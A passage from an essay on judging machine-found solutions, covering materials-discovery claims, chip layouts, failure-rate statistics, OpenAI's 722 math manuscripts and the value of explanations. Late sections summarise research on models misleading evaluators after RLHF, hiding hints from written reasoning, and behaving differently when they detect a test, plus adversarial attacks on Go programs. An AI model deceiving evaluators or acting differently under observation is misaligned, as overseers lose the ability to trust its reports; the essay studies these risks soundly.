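Most of GNoME's predictions remain untested, so its database is best treated as a list of candidates to test. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used machine learning to estimate which of 554,054 GNoME structures chemists could make. Of these, 92,310 met both of its criteria, and 17 of the full set matched compounds chemists had recently made. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) narrowed 4.4 million simulated crystals to 24 candidates. Leeman and colleagues noticed the disorder problem in the small part of GNoME's database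 they examined, but nobody knows how common it is in the rest.

Microsoft's MatterGen ran into the same problem. In 2025 its developers reported that it had predicted a new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and that they had made a disordered version. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) reanalysed their X-ray data and identified the product as essentially a material first reported in 1971. That material was in MatterGen's training data and in the collection its developers used to check for novelty. The two descriptions of the crystal look different until one is rotated by 90 degrees. The developers also got the composition wrong because they fitted their data with a model in which the atoms did not move at all, which is physically impossible.

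The compound was supposed to be exceptionally hard, but its measured bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, was 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known material. The known material would therefore have been the better choice for a buyer, regardless of whether the compound was new.

### Google's chip layouts

The dispute about machine-made chip layouts is about whether they are better than the alternatives. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that an AI system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, and that its layouts were at least comparable to those of human engineers in power use, speed and area. The system learned from a quick score based on wire length and crowding, because evaluating each layout fully would have taken too long. Outsiders could not repeat the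 main comparison because it used Google's confidential chips.

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt what they could from the public code. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they found that a commercial program and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, often did better on the circuits they tested. Kahng retracted an approving commentary he had written for *Nature* about the original paper.

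Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean objected in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had not first trained the system on other chips, had used much less computing power and had tested circuits based on older technology. They also pointed out that Google had manufactured several generations of chips with the system's layouts. *Nature* kept the paper and published an addendum in September 2024, and Google released a pre-trained version of the system.

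At the end of 2024 the two sides still had not agreed on a test. The manufactured chips are strong evidence that the layouts work, but not that they beat the best alternative for the same circuits. An outside team could settle whether they do by giving each method the same modern circuits and computing time, then measuring the finished layouts in full.

### Keeping the final test out of the search

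When a test helps to choose a winner, the winner's score on that test will usually be too high, an effect called the optimiser's curse. This weakens the evidence from the quick score for chip layouts and from the software that helped to select proteins. It does not affect the laboratory test of the proteins, because Onava ran that test after the selection and OpenAI reported the failures as well as the hits.

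The person who will rely on a design should therefore choose the final test before seeing the candidates, and keep its details from the producer. For the fan, the test could be a wind-tunnel trial at pressures the producer does not know. If the fan fails and the producer uses the results to revise it, the test has begun to guide the search, so the revised fan needs a new test.

### Testing a strange design at its limits

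Ordinary fans have run for years with dusty blades, on hot days and behind blocked filters, so engineers know how they perform even in conditions that no specification covers. A fan with an unfamiliar design has no such history, and the search that produced it may also have removed the safety margin. If a thicker blade uses one more watt and helps only in conditions that the evaluator leaves out, the search will select the thinner blade.

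The recipient should test the fan at both ends of its range of speed, temperature, humidity, dust and voltage. Some faults appear only when two extremes coincide, so the tests should cover all 32 combinations, which is manageable for a fan. It also helps to push a few copies until they break, because a fan that fails at 10% above its top speed and one that fails at three times its top speed would both pass a test at top speed.

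Testing a design in different surroundings can reveal that it depends on an accidental feature of the original ones. The evolved "oscillator" that was really a radio would have failed as soon as someone moved it away from the computers whose signals it was picking up.

### When the outcome takes years

The Swedish trial finished enrolling women in December 2022 but did not report interval cancers until January 2026, because they can take two years to appear. Earlier results had shown a 44% fall in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer. Early measures are useful but can mislead, since a screening tool could find more cancers by picking up slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers were worth waiting for because they include the cancers that screening missed.

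Engineers can sometimes shorten the wait by heating the material. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with each rise of 10°C, so a plastic blade at 60°C may age about 16 times as fast as one at 20°C. Ten years of ageing would then take about seven and a half months. This works only if heat speeds up whatever would eventually break the blade, so it would miss damage from frost or repeated starts and stops.

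Other failures will appear only in use, and a short period without any is weak evidence of reliability. If each of n fans has the same chance p of failing within a year, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so if 300 fans run for a year without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% a year. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 fans running for a year without a failure. The rate may also rise as the fans age.

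An owner can limit the damage by installing a few fans well before the rest, so that any faults appear in those first. The owner should decide beforehand how much vibration or power use would justify removing a fan, and keep the old fans until the new ones have lasted through at least one summer and one winter. These precautions assume that future conditions will resemble past ones and that nobody is trying to make the fans fail.

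## What a record of past success supports

When a solution has no certificate or formal proof and there is no time for a trial, the recipient may have little to go on except how the machine's earlier solutions turned out. People routinely rely on such records. A driver follows a satnav through an unfamiliar town because its earlier routes worked, and a doctor acts on a blood analyser's results without having studied its circuits. A machine-found solution is a harder case because it may be unlike anything the machine has produced before.

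### The argument for trusting a reliable process

Computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek defend, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman to computer simulations. Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. One of his examples is an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, while an unreliable one that made a good cup by luck could easily make a bad one next time. The drinker doesn't need to know how either machine works.

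Durán and Formanek also make the theory stricter. In Goldman's version, the process has to be reliable, but the person needs no reason to think it is. Durán and Formanek expect researchers to have reasons and to defend them. Someone who trusts a simulation because it passed a test should be able to explain why the test is a good one. That explanation may need support as well, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

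Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the theory to other algorithms, including machine learning, and grouped the evidence of reliability into three types.

| Type of evidence | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, testing, handling of data and errors | Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses because its makers had not tested its software thoroughly |
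| Scientific practice | Whether the algorithm uses sound concepts and expert knowledge | BenevolentAI, a system that looks for drug treatments, builds in known links between genes, diseases and drugs |
| Social scrutiny | Whether other people have repeated, tested and debated the results | When BenevolentAI proposed an arthritis drug for Covid-19, other researchers warned that it could harm patients with weak immune systems |

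A history of success is mostly evidence about technical performance, and Durán argues that good performance is necessary but not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the high score probably reflected a real pattern in the photographs.

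The labels recorded whom the authorities had convicted or were looking for, which depends on laws, policing and courts as well as on what people do. The network had no information about any of these. Its score is evidence that it could reproduce the labels on similar photographs, but does not justify believing that a stranger is a criminal.

### When an output has no precedent

A system's overall success rate can differ from its success rate on a particular kind of problem. Suppose a system has produced 90 short proofs, all correct, and 10 long ones, of which 5 were correct. Its overall success rate is 95%, but a better starting estimate for a new long proof is 50%, and even that figure rests on just ten cases. If the new proof is longer than any of the others and in a different field, the system has no record on proofs like it.

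In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) accept part of this objection. Their claims about reliability apply to how a person and an AI system make predictions as a team, not to any single prediction. A doctor therefore cannot tell from a team's past accuracy whether to follow the AI's advice about a particular patient. Ferrario and colleagues also warn that a good overall score can hide a much higher error rate for some groups of people.

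A reliabilist can reply that every output is new in some way. When a calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers, it may well be the first time anyone has multiplied that pair, but nobody doubts the answer. The calculator follows the same procedure for every pair, so its past successes are evidence that it will get a new pair right. Durán allows for this by defining reliability as a propensity to give results that are usually correct across an appropriate range of cases, including new ones. Past results are one kind of evidence for that propensity, alongside tests and knowledge of how the instrument works.

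A record of past success supports trusting a new kind of solution only if what is new about it doesn't affect how reliably the process works. A calculator with a perfect record on small numbers will still round a product that has more digits than it can display, and people couldn't learn this from its record. They can foresee it because they know how calculators work, but nobody knows in the same detail what a large neural network's accuracy depends on. Someone who receives an unusual solution from a network should therefore look for earlier solutions that were unusual in similar ways and that people later checked, since ten of those may be better evidence than a thousand routine successes.

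The earlier solutions should also have been selected in the same way as the new one. If a search returns the best of 10,000 candidates, the recipient needs to know how previous winners performed, because a winner's score tends to overstate its merit more than a typical candidate's does.

### How much a clean record can prove

The rule from the fan example applies to any clean record. If n independent checks find no errors, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20.

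| Checks with no failures | Failure rate is probably below | Chance of at least one failure in the next 100 outputs, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. After 300 clean checks, someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance that the next output is wrong at 1 in 302, or about 0.3%. But the upper limit matters when a mistake would be serious, and it falls slowly as clean checks accumulate. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million outputs would take about three million clean checks, which is impractical for bridges and difficult proofs.

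The formula assumes that a check always catches an error. The AI reviewers in the Singapore study of feedback on pupils' programs caught less than 25% of incorrect feedback. If a reviewer catches a quarter of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 clean reviews is 4% instead of 1%.

It also assumes that outputs fail independently. Suppose 300 proofs come in 30 groups of ten, and the proofs in each group depend on the same lemma. If the main danger is a false lemma, checking all 300 amounts to about 30 independent checks, and the limit is 10%.

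Finally, a record of past success supports an upper limit on the failure rate only for similar cases from the same system. Three hundred correct short proofs don't establish a limit on the failure rate for 200-page ones, and a new version of a model may have faults that the old one lacked.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows how hard it is to get a failure rate from a real record. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The results are grouped into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From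 An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it (Infobae, 2026). According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), none of the three belonged to a group with Lean proofs. Some of the changes to the 14 revised manuscripts repaired proofs or corrected statements, and one updated a citation.

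OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts after someone found them to be wrong, so at least 0.4% were wrong. To find the actual error rate, people would have had to check all 722, and a day after the release they had barely begun. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found it overwhelming just to go through the summaries, which filled about 40 pages.

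Suppose that people had carefully read one manuscript in 20 by the time of the withdrawals, and that those manuscripts were typical. Three bad manuscripts among those 36 would suggest about 60 bad ones in the whole collection, or 8%. Nobody has published the actual share, so the rate could be higher or lower. The three withdrawals are also weaker evidence than three separate mistakes would be, because they all came from a single mistake.

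Counting the revised manuscripts as well gives 17 out of 722, or 2.4%, but that includes changes that did not affect whether a proof was correct. The formally proved results need a separate count, because Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on a sign error. If 42% of the manuscripts were formally proved, as with the main results, about 420 were not, and the error rate among those is at least 0.7%. That group's rate is the better starting point for someone who receives an unformalised proof from the same model.

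Two days after the release, Scientific American still counted three withdrawals, according to another Infobae report. It is too soon for that count to be reassuring, because mathematicians may need months or years to understand all the material. Andrew Sutherland, who also checked the Riemann proof, expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI keeps old versions and records corrections as new versions, so anyone can update the count.

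Reports also differ on who found the first errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found them, which would mean its own checking was still catching errors after publication. Infobae's second report credits outside experts. That would be more worrying, because they would have found a serious error within a day despite having read little of the collection.

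A random audit would give a much better estimate. Specialists could choose 60 of the unformalised manuscripts at random and referee each one in full. If they found three wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. The estimate would also apply to the manuscripts nobody had read. The audit would take a lot of expert time, but much less than refereeing everything.

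### Why failed attempts matter

Someone given a finished proof wants to know how often the model's finished proofs are correct. The model's failures on thousands of other problems are relevant because it may have presented false proofs for some of them instead of reporting that it had no solution, and those false proofs lower the rate.

Suppose a model finds correct proofs for 400 of 4,000 problems. Before publication, its developers check every proof and catch 95% of the false ones without rejecting any correct ones. If the model presents a false proof for half of the other 3,600 problems, 90 of those 1,800 proofs will get through, and about 18% of the published proofs will be wrong. If it presents a false proof for only 5% of those problems, 9 out of 180 will get through, and about 2% of the published proofs will be wrong, even though the number of correct proofs is the same.

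A model's instructions can affect which kind of failure is more common. In its prompt, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". Such an instruction may stop a model from giving up too early, but it may also encourage the model to present a weak argument as a full solution.

OpenAI did at least give an approximate number of attempts in October. When it released ten proofs in August, it said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

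### What the advisory group asks laboratories to disclose

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. After OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board, they chose instead to form an independent group that takes no payment and has no power over companies' decisions.

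AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians and appeared a week before OpenAI's release. The table compares several of its requests with OpenAI's disclosures, as described in news reports.

| What AGMAI asks for | How it helps someone judge the record | What OpenAI disclosed in October |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | Shows whether the record belongs to the model they are using | No name |
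| The prompts | Lets others repeat the attempt and see how much help the model had | No full prompts |
| Summaries of the reasoning | Can reveal hints, borrowed ideas and abandoned approaches | Summaries for 10 families of results |
| Time and estimated cost for each result | Gives a sense of how much searching lay behind it | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | Puts the successes in proportion | The approximate total attempted, but not a list of the failures |
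| How the laboratory chose the problems | Shows which future problems the record might apply to | Little detail |

If a model picks problems that suit its methods, its success rate will be a poor guide to how it will do on a problem that someone else brings to it. Some mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI's model had posed a few of the problems itself. These problems were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's question about this, according to Infobae.

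Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model could not solve. A list would let a specialist see whether the failures cluster in one field or among problems that need long arguments. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland would treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the results. The number of attempts does not affect whether a proof is correct, but it matters when judging the model by its record. A model that solves a problem at the first attempt is a better source than one that needs a hundred attempts and an expert to pick out the correct one.

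AGMAI also asks laboratories to formalise proofs as far as possible and state clearly which ones they have not formalised. It would prefer them to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use at all.

### Whether a record carries over to new conditions

Durán and Formanek warn that a method that succeeded in one field can be unreliable in a completely different one. Durán later argued that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Durán describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations were close to the local doctors' best judgement. The local doctors may sometimes have been wrong. Some reports also found that IBM had exaggerated the system's abilities, so the American record may have been weaker than it looked.

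People can also make a record obsolete by acting on it. Durán describes a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, which was statistically accurate because doctors had been giving those patients more intensive care. If a hospital had used the predictions to send asthma patients home, it would have removed the care that made the predictions accurate.

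Go programs have one of the strongest records in AI, but that record does not cover opponents trained to find their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat it.

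The attacking program's most effective trick was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late, and lost all of it. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs, so checking with a second program would have given little protection. People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help, the Financial Times reported in 2023.

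KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

KataGo's games against ordinary opponents are good evidence that it rarely blunders when both sides are trying to play well, but they don't show how often it blunders against an opponent that is looking for its weaknesses. The same problem can arise without such an opponent, because a search that uses an AI model to evaluate candidates tends to find the ones that the model badly overrates. A model that has judged thousands of ordinary designs correctly may therefore misjudge the one design that a long search has found.

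A high score on a single attempt can hide inconsistency. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of questions correctly on one try. If it always fails the same 3% and always gets the others right, it will answer 97% of the questions correctly five times in a row. If it instead has an independent 3% chance of failing each question on each try, it will answer only about 86% of them correctly five times in a row.

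A score from one try is the same in both cases, but a recipient can often ask a model to solve the same problem several times, with the statement reworded. Conflicting answers are a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the solution is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

A record can also make a machine look worse than it is if the answer key contains mistakes. Suppose examiners compare a model's answers to 50 physics calculations with a key that people wrote, and 45 match. The examiners recheck the other five and find that the model was right and the key was wrong in four cases, which raises the model's score from 45 to 49.

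Even with one failure in 50, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 9%. The corrections may also bias the score. If examiners recheck only the answers that disagree with the key, the score can rise but never fall, because they will miss errors that the model and the key share. Rechecking a random sample of the matching answers would show whether this is happening. As models become more accurate than the people who write the keys, a disagreement is increasingly a reason to check both the answer and the key.

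**Models that recognise a test.** All of these comparisons assume that a model works the same way in a test as in use. But models sometimes write during a test that it might be one, and they may behave differently when they detect no signs of a test. This matters most for tests of whether a model will cheat or hide a fault, and less for tests of whether it can do a calculation. People can reduce the problem by giving a model real tasks and later checking a random sample of its solutions in full.

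## What an explanation adds

People can check a solution, or trust the record of the machine that found it, without knowing why it works. Mathematicians and philosophers have disagreed about whether that is enough since Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help prove the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match.

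### The four-colour theorem

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed, largely by hand, that this map would have to contain at least one. A computer then showed that each arrangement could be replaced with a simpler one, the smaller map coloured with four colours, and that colouring used to colour the original map with the same four. The smallest map that needs five colours would therefore need only four, which is a contradiction, so no such map exists.

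The proof of the four-color theorem took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat the computer's work by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this had changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians can follow a traditional proof from beginning to end. They believed this one because their experience with computers led them to think the computer had worked correctly. Tymoczko accepted the theorem but concluded that it rested partly on an experiment.

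Tymoczko also imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon. Simon's colleagues can follow his early proofs, but his later ones are too long for them, and eventually they accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

Several philosophers replied that nothing fundamental had changed. Paul Teller argued in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and that a computer gives them another way. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that proofs done by hand rely on experience too. For example, someone who adds up a long column of numbers trusts their memory, handwriting and past success at arithmetic.

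Tyler Burge argues in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that people are entitled to accept a claim they understand, without first gathering evidence about its source, unless they have a reason for doubt. Looking at a screen lets them receive the claim but is not their reason for believing it. On this view, a person can learn a theorem from a computer without relying on experimental evidence for it.

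All of these positions allow that the computer might have made a mistake. They differ about what kind of knowledge people have if it didn't. Burge's starting point is less useful for proofs written by language models, because these models are known to write false arguments as clearly as true ones. This gives readers a reason for doubt, so they again need the proof to be checked.

Later work made the four-colour proof easier to trust. In 1997 Neil Robertson and colleagues published a simpler version with 633 arrangements, and by 2005 Georges Gonthier had a formal proof. People then had to trust only a small checker that many others had used, instead of programs written for this one problem. The checker still runs on a computer, so a weaker form of Tymoczko's argument applies to it.

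None of these proofs gives a short reason why four colours are enough. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and reflected mathematicians' desire to understand it.

### Verified but not understood

AI has put many more mathematicians in this position. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen responds to an OpenAI proof that starts where one of his own papers left off. The problem is whether, in games whose players share quantum entanglement, playing many rounds at once makes winning all of them much harder. Yuen presumes the proof is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version. But he found the model's account of its reasoning "interesting but opaque", with a leap of intuition at the point where a reader would most want help.

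Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, had a similar experience in October 2026, according to Vedomosti's *FT*, which summarises a Financial Times report. An OpenAI proof simplified his research but did not make clear why the result was true, and he did not know whether anyone understood it. His supervisor, Ana Caraiani, thinks it is important to know why an answer is right. Marcus du Sautoy was more cheerful, as AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years. He expected that he would otherwise have died without knowing the answer.

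Kevin Buzzard is less troubled by proofs that nobody fully understands, because mathematics already has them. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, he describes papers with 20 authors who each understand only their own part. Someone who finds a problem in such a paper can ask whoever wrote that part, but a machine's proof may have no part that anyone understands.

Others think a proof loses much of its value if it brings no understanding. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that a result contributes intuition, techniques and new perspectives as well as a true statement. In a lecture at Caltech that October, Terence Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but are not their destination. Tao thinks people often learn more from failed attempts than from the final solution, so they can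 learn less when a machine goes straight to the solution.

None of these mathematicians argues that a checked theorem is false because nobody understands it. Computational reliabilism, which Durán defends, also allows people to believe a result without seeing how the machine reached it. The remaining question is what else people would gain from an explanation.

### What people can do with an explanation

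An explanation can help people find errors. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist, collected 50 unpublished calculations to test AI models, and GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' answers on almost 90% of them. Where the answers differed, Raju and his colleagues gave the model the experts' full solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. It pointed to subtle errors in the experts' work, and its final score was 49 out of 50, according to Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now has the model check one of his old papers each day.

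A written argument gives reviewers something to examine, but they miss mistakes. Liu describes OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing mathematics, which found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, which experts confirmed, but the papers' main conclusions still held. OSVerify also found a major error in a proof drafted by GPT-6 Pro. After GPT-6 Pro repaired it, three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof.

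Explanations can also show where a solution stops working. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of techniques from OpenAI's October manuscripts, identifies the central trick in a manuscript on fluids that can carry out any computation: choose the flow first, then define the outside force as whatever makes the equations balance. Anyone who understands this can see how much the result depends on the freedom to choose the force. The result gives no reason to think that a fluid with no outside force could compute anything, and a reader would also want to know whether the required force is reasonable.

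An explanation can also help people decide how to test a design. Suppose the fan with twisted blades saves power because air flows smoothly along the twist. An owner who knows this has a reason to test the fan with dirt on its blades, since a rough surface might disturb the flow. Without the explanation, the owner would have to guess which of many conditions to test.

People who want to build on a solution often need its method. A mathematician can cite a verified theorem without understanding the proof, but cannot easily adapt the proof to a different problem. One of the October manuscripts is about how many extra electrons an atom can hold. Its method uses blurred information about where the electrons are. Using this information adds an amount of energy that depends on how unlikely the information is, but not on how many electrons there are. Someone studying another system with many particles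 might be able to use the same idea, but would need to find it first. *What the Machine Invented* is an attempt to make that easier.

An explanation is worth having for people who simply want to understand, even if it changes no decision and reveals no error. Wanting to understand is a good reason for a mathematician to spend a month on a proof, but it doesn't make the theorem more likely to be true.

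An explanation can replace a separate check only if people can check the explanation itself. An account of a calculation that includes every step amounts to a proof. A plausible explanation of why a fan should be efficient is weaker evidence than a wind-tunnel test, because many such explanations turn out to be false.

### An explanation made afterwards

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture came with a quick check but no explanation. Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, describes its original form as looking like "a massive miracle". He then rebuilt it from the multiplication of a linear polynomial L and a quadratic polynomial Q:

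L = az + bw

Q = cz² + dzw + ew²

The goal is a map that sends some distant points to the same place but never two nearby ones. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic Q to get a cubic almost works. If L and Q have no root in common, a small change to them leaves their roots apart, so one can still tell which of the cubic's roots came from L. But any of the cubic's three linear factors can be L, so three distant pairs give the same product.

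Two more steps are needed. Doubling L and halving Q does not change the product, so Tao fixes the scale with an equation that also keeps the roots apart:

a²e − abd + cb² = 1

He then keeps only the cubics in which the coefficient of z²w is 1, so ad + bc = 1. Two conditions on five coefficients leave three dimensions, and the set of remaining cubics is also three-dimensional.

The three points in the published counterexample are the three ways of splitting a single cubic, z²w − w³/4, into L and Q. The first coordinate of each point is a, the coefficient of z in L.

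| L | Q | Point in the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| w | z² − w²/4 | (0, 0, −1/4) |
| z − w/2 | zw + w²/2 | (1, −3/2, 13/2) |
| −z − w/2 | −zw + w²/2 | (−1, 3/2, 13/2) |

The conjecture is about maps on ordinary three-dimensional space, but the pairs that satisfy both equations might still form some other shape. When a is not zero, the equations determine d and e from a, b and c. When a is zero, they become cb² = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to be 1 and leave d and e free. Tao shows by calculation that these pieces fit together smoothly into ordinary space. They do so only because of how he chose which cubics to keep, the step he cannot fully explain geometrically.

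Tao's explanation turned three lines of unexplained algebra into a method that someone could try with polynomials of other degrees. It also replaced more than a thousand coincidental cancellations of coefficients with one surprising fact about a shape.

Other explanations of the same result are less complete. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen use simple properties to explain why certain combinations of variables appear in the counterexample, but not why those combinations have their particular coefficients.

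### Explanations that mislead

Tao could test each step of his explanation. Most people who receive an explanation from a machine have less time and knowledge than he did. Experiments suggest that the explanation often makes them more willing to accept the answer, right or wrong.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI assistant to help them judge whether product reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people were. People did better with its help than alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, including the wrong ones.

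Whether this does harm depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose people accept 70% of a machine's answers, and explanations raise that to 80% without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are right, the share that people judge correctly, by accepting right answers or rejecting wrong ones, rises from 62% to 68%. If only 15% are right, as with the candidates that passed a fairly good test when 1 in 100 was good to begin with, that share falls from 36% to 29%. Persuasive explanations are therefore most harmful when a search has produced mostly bad candidates.

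Explanations are more useful when they make answers easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people, who used a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation marked the route. Following a marked route is much less work than solving a hard maze, and a route that runs through a wall is obviously wrong. The explanation made little difference in easier mazes, where people could check the answer without much help.

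Mistakes in a written explanation are rarely so easy to see. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. People were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with passages from a search engine and 74% with explanations from ChatGPT, which were also quicker to read. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 49% on the same claims without help.

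These studies used older models, but work from 2025 found a similar pattern. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

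In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, and people could do most of the tasks unaided. Readers will probably be even less able to spot a bad explanation of a solution that nobody could have found, though none of these studies tested that.

Training can make the problem worse. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human approval and so rewards an answer that seems right as much as one that is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions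 and 18.3 points for the programs.

On the questions, the models learned to invent or select evidence and to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try but failed on other inputs. OpenAI's experiments with a "sneaky" prover had shown that deliberate training can make wrong solutions more convincing, and here the effect appeared without anyone intending it. The models were small and the evaluators were short of time, so the figures may not apply to current models or patient experts, but the incentive is the same wherever models are rewarded for approval.

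An explanation can also leave out how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to choose its answer, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Such an omission hardly matters for a proof, because a valid argument is valid however the model found it, but it matters more for a diagnosis. A doctor might accept a model's reasons for suspecting pneumonia when the model had instead relied on a note in the patient's file.

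Tao told Live Science that experts could often tell early on that a paper was not worth reading, because terrible mathematicians were usually terrible writers too and emphasised the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. Clumsy writing has also become a weaker sign of bad work. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, told Understanding AI that many recent AI-assisted papers were poorly written but probably sound.

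### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People may be able to learn from a machine even if it cannot put its knowledge into words. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far better than any person. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that chess players did not already have.

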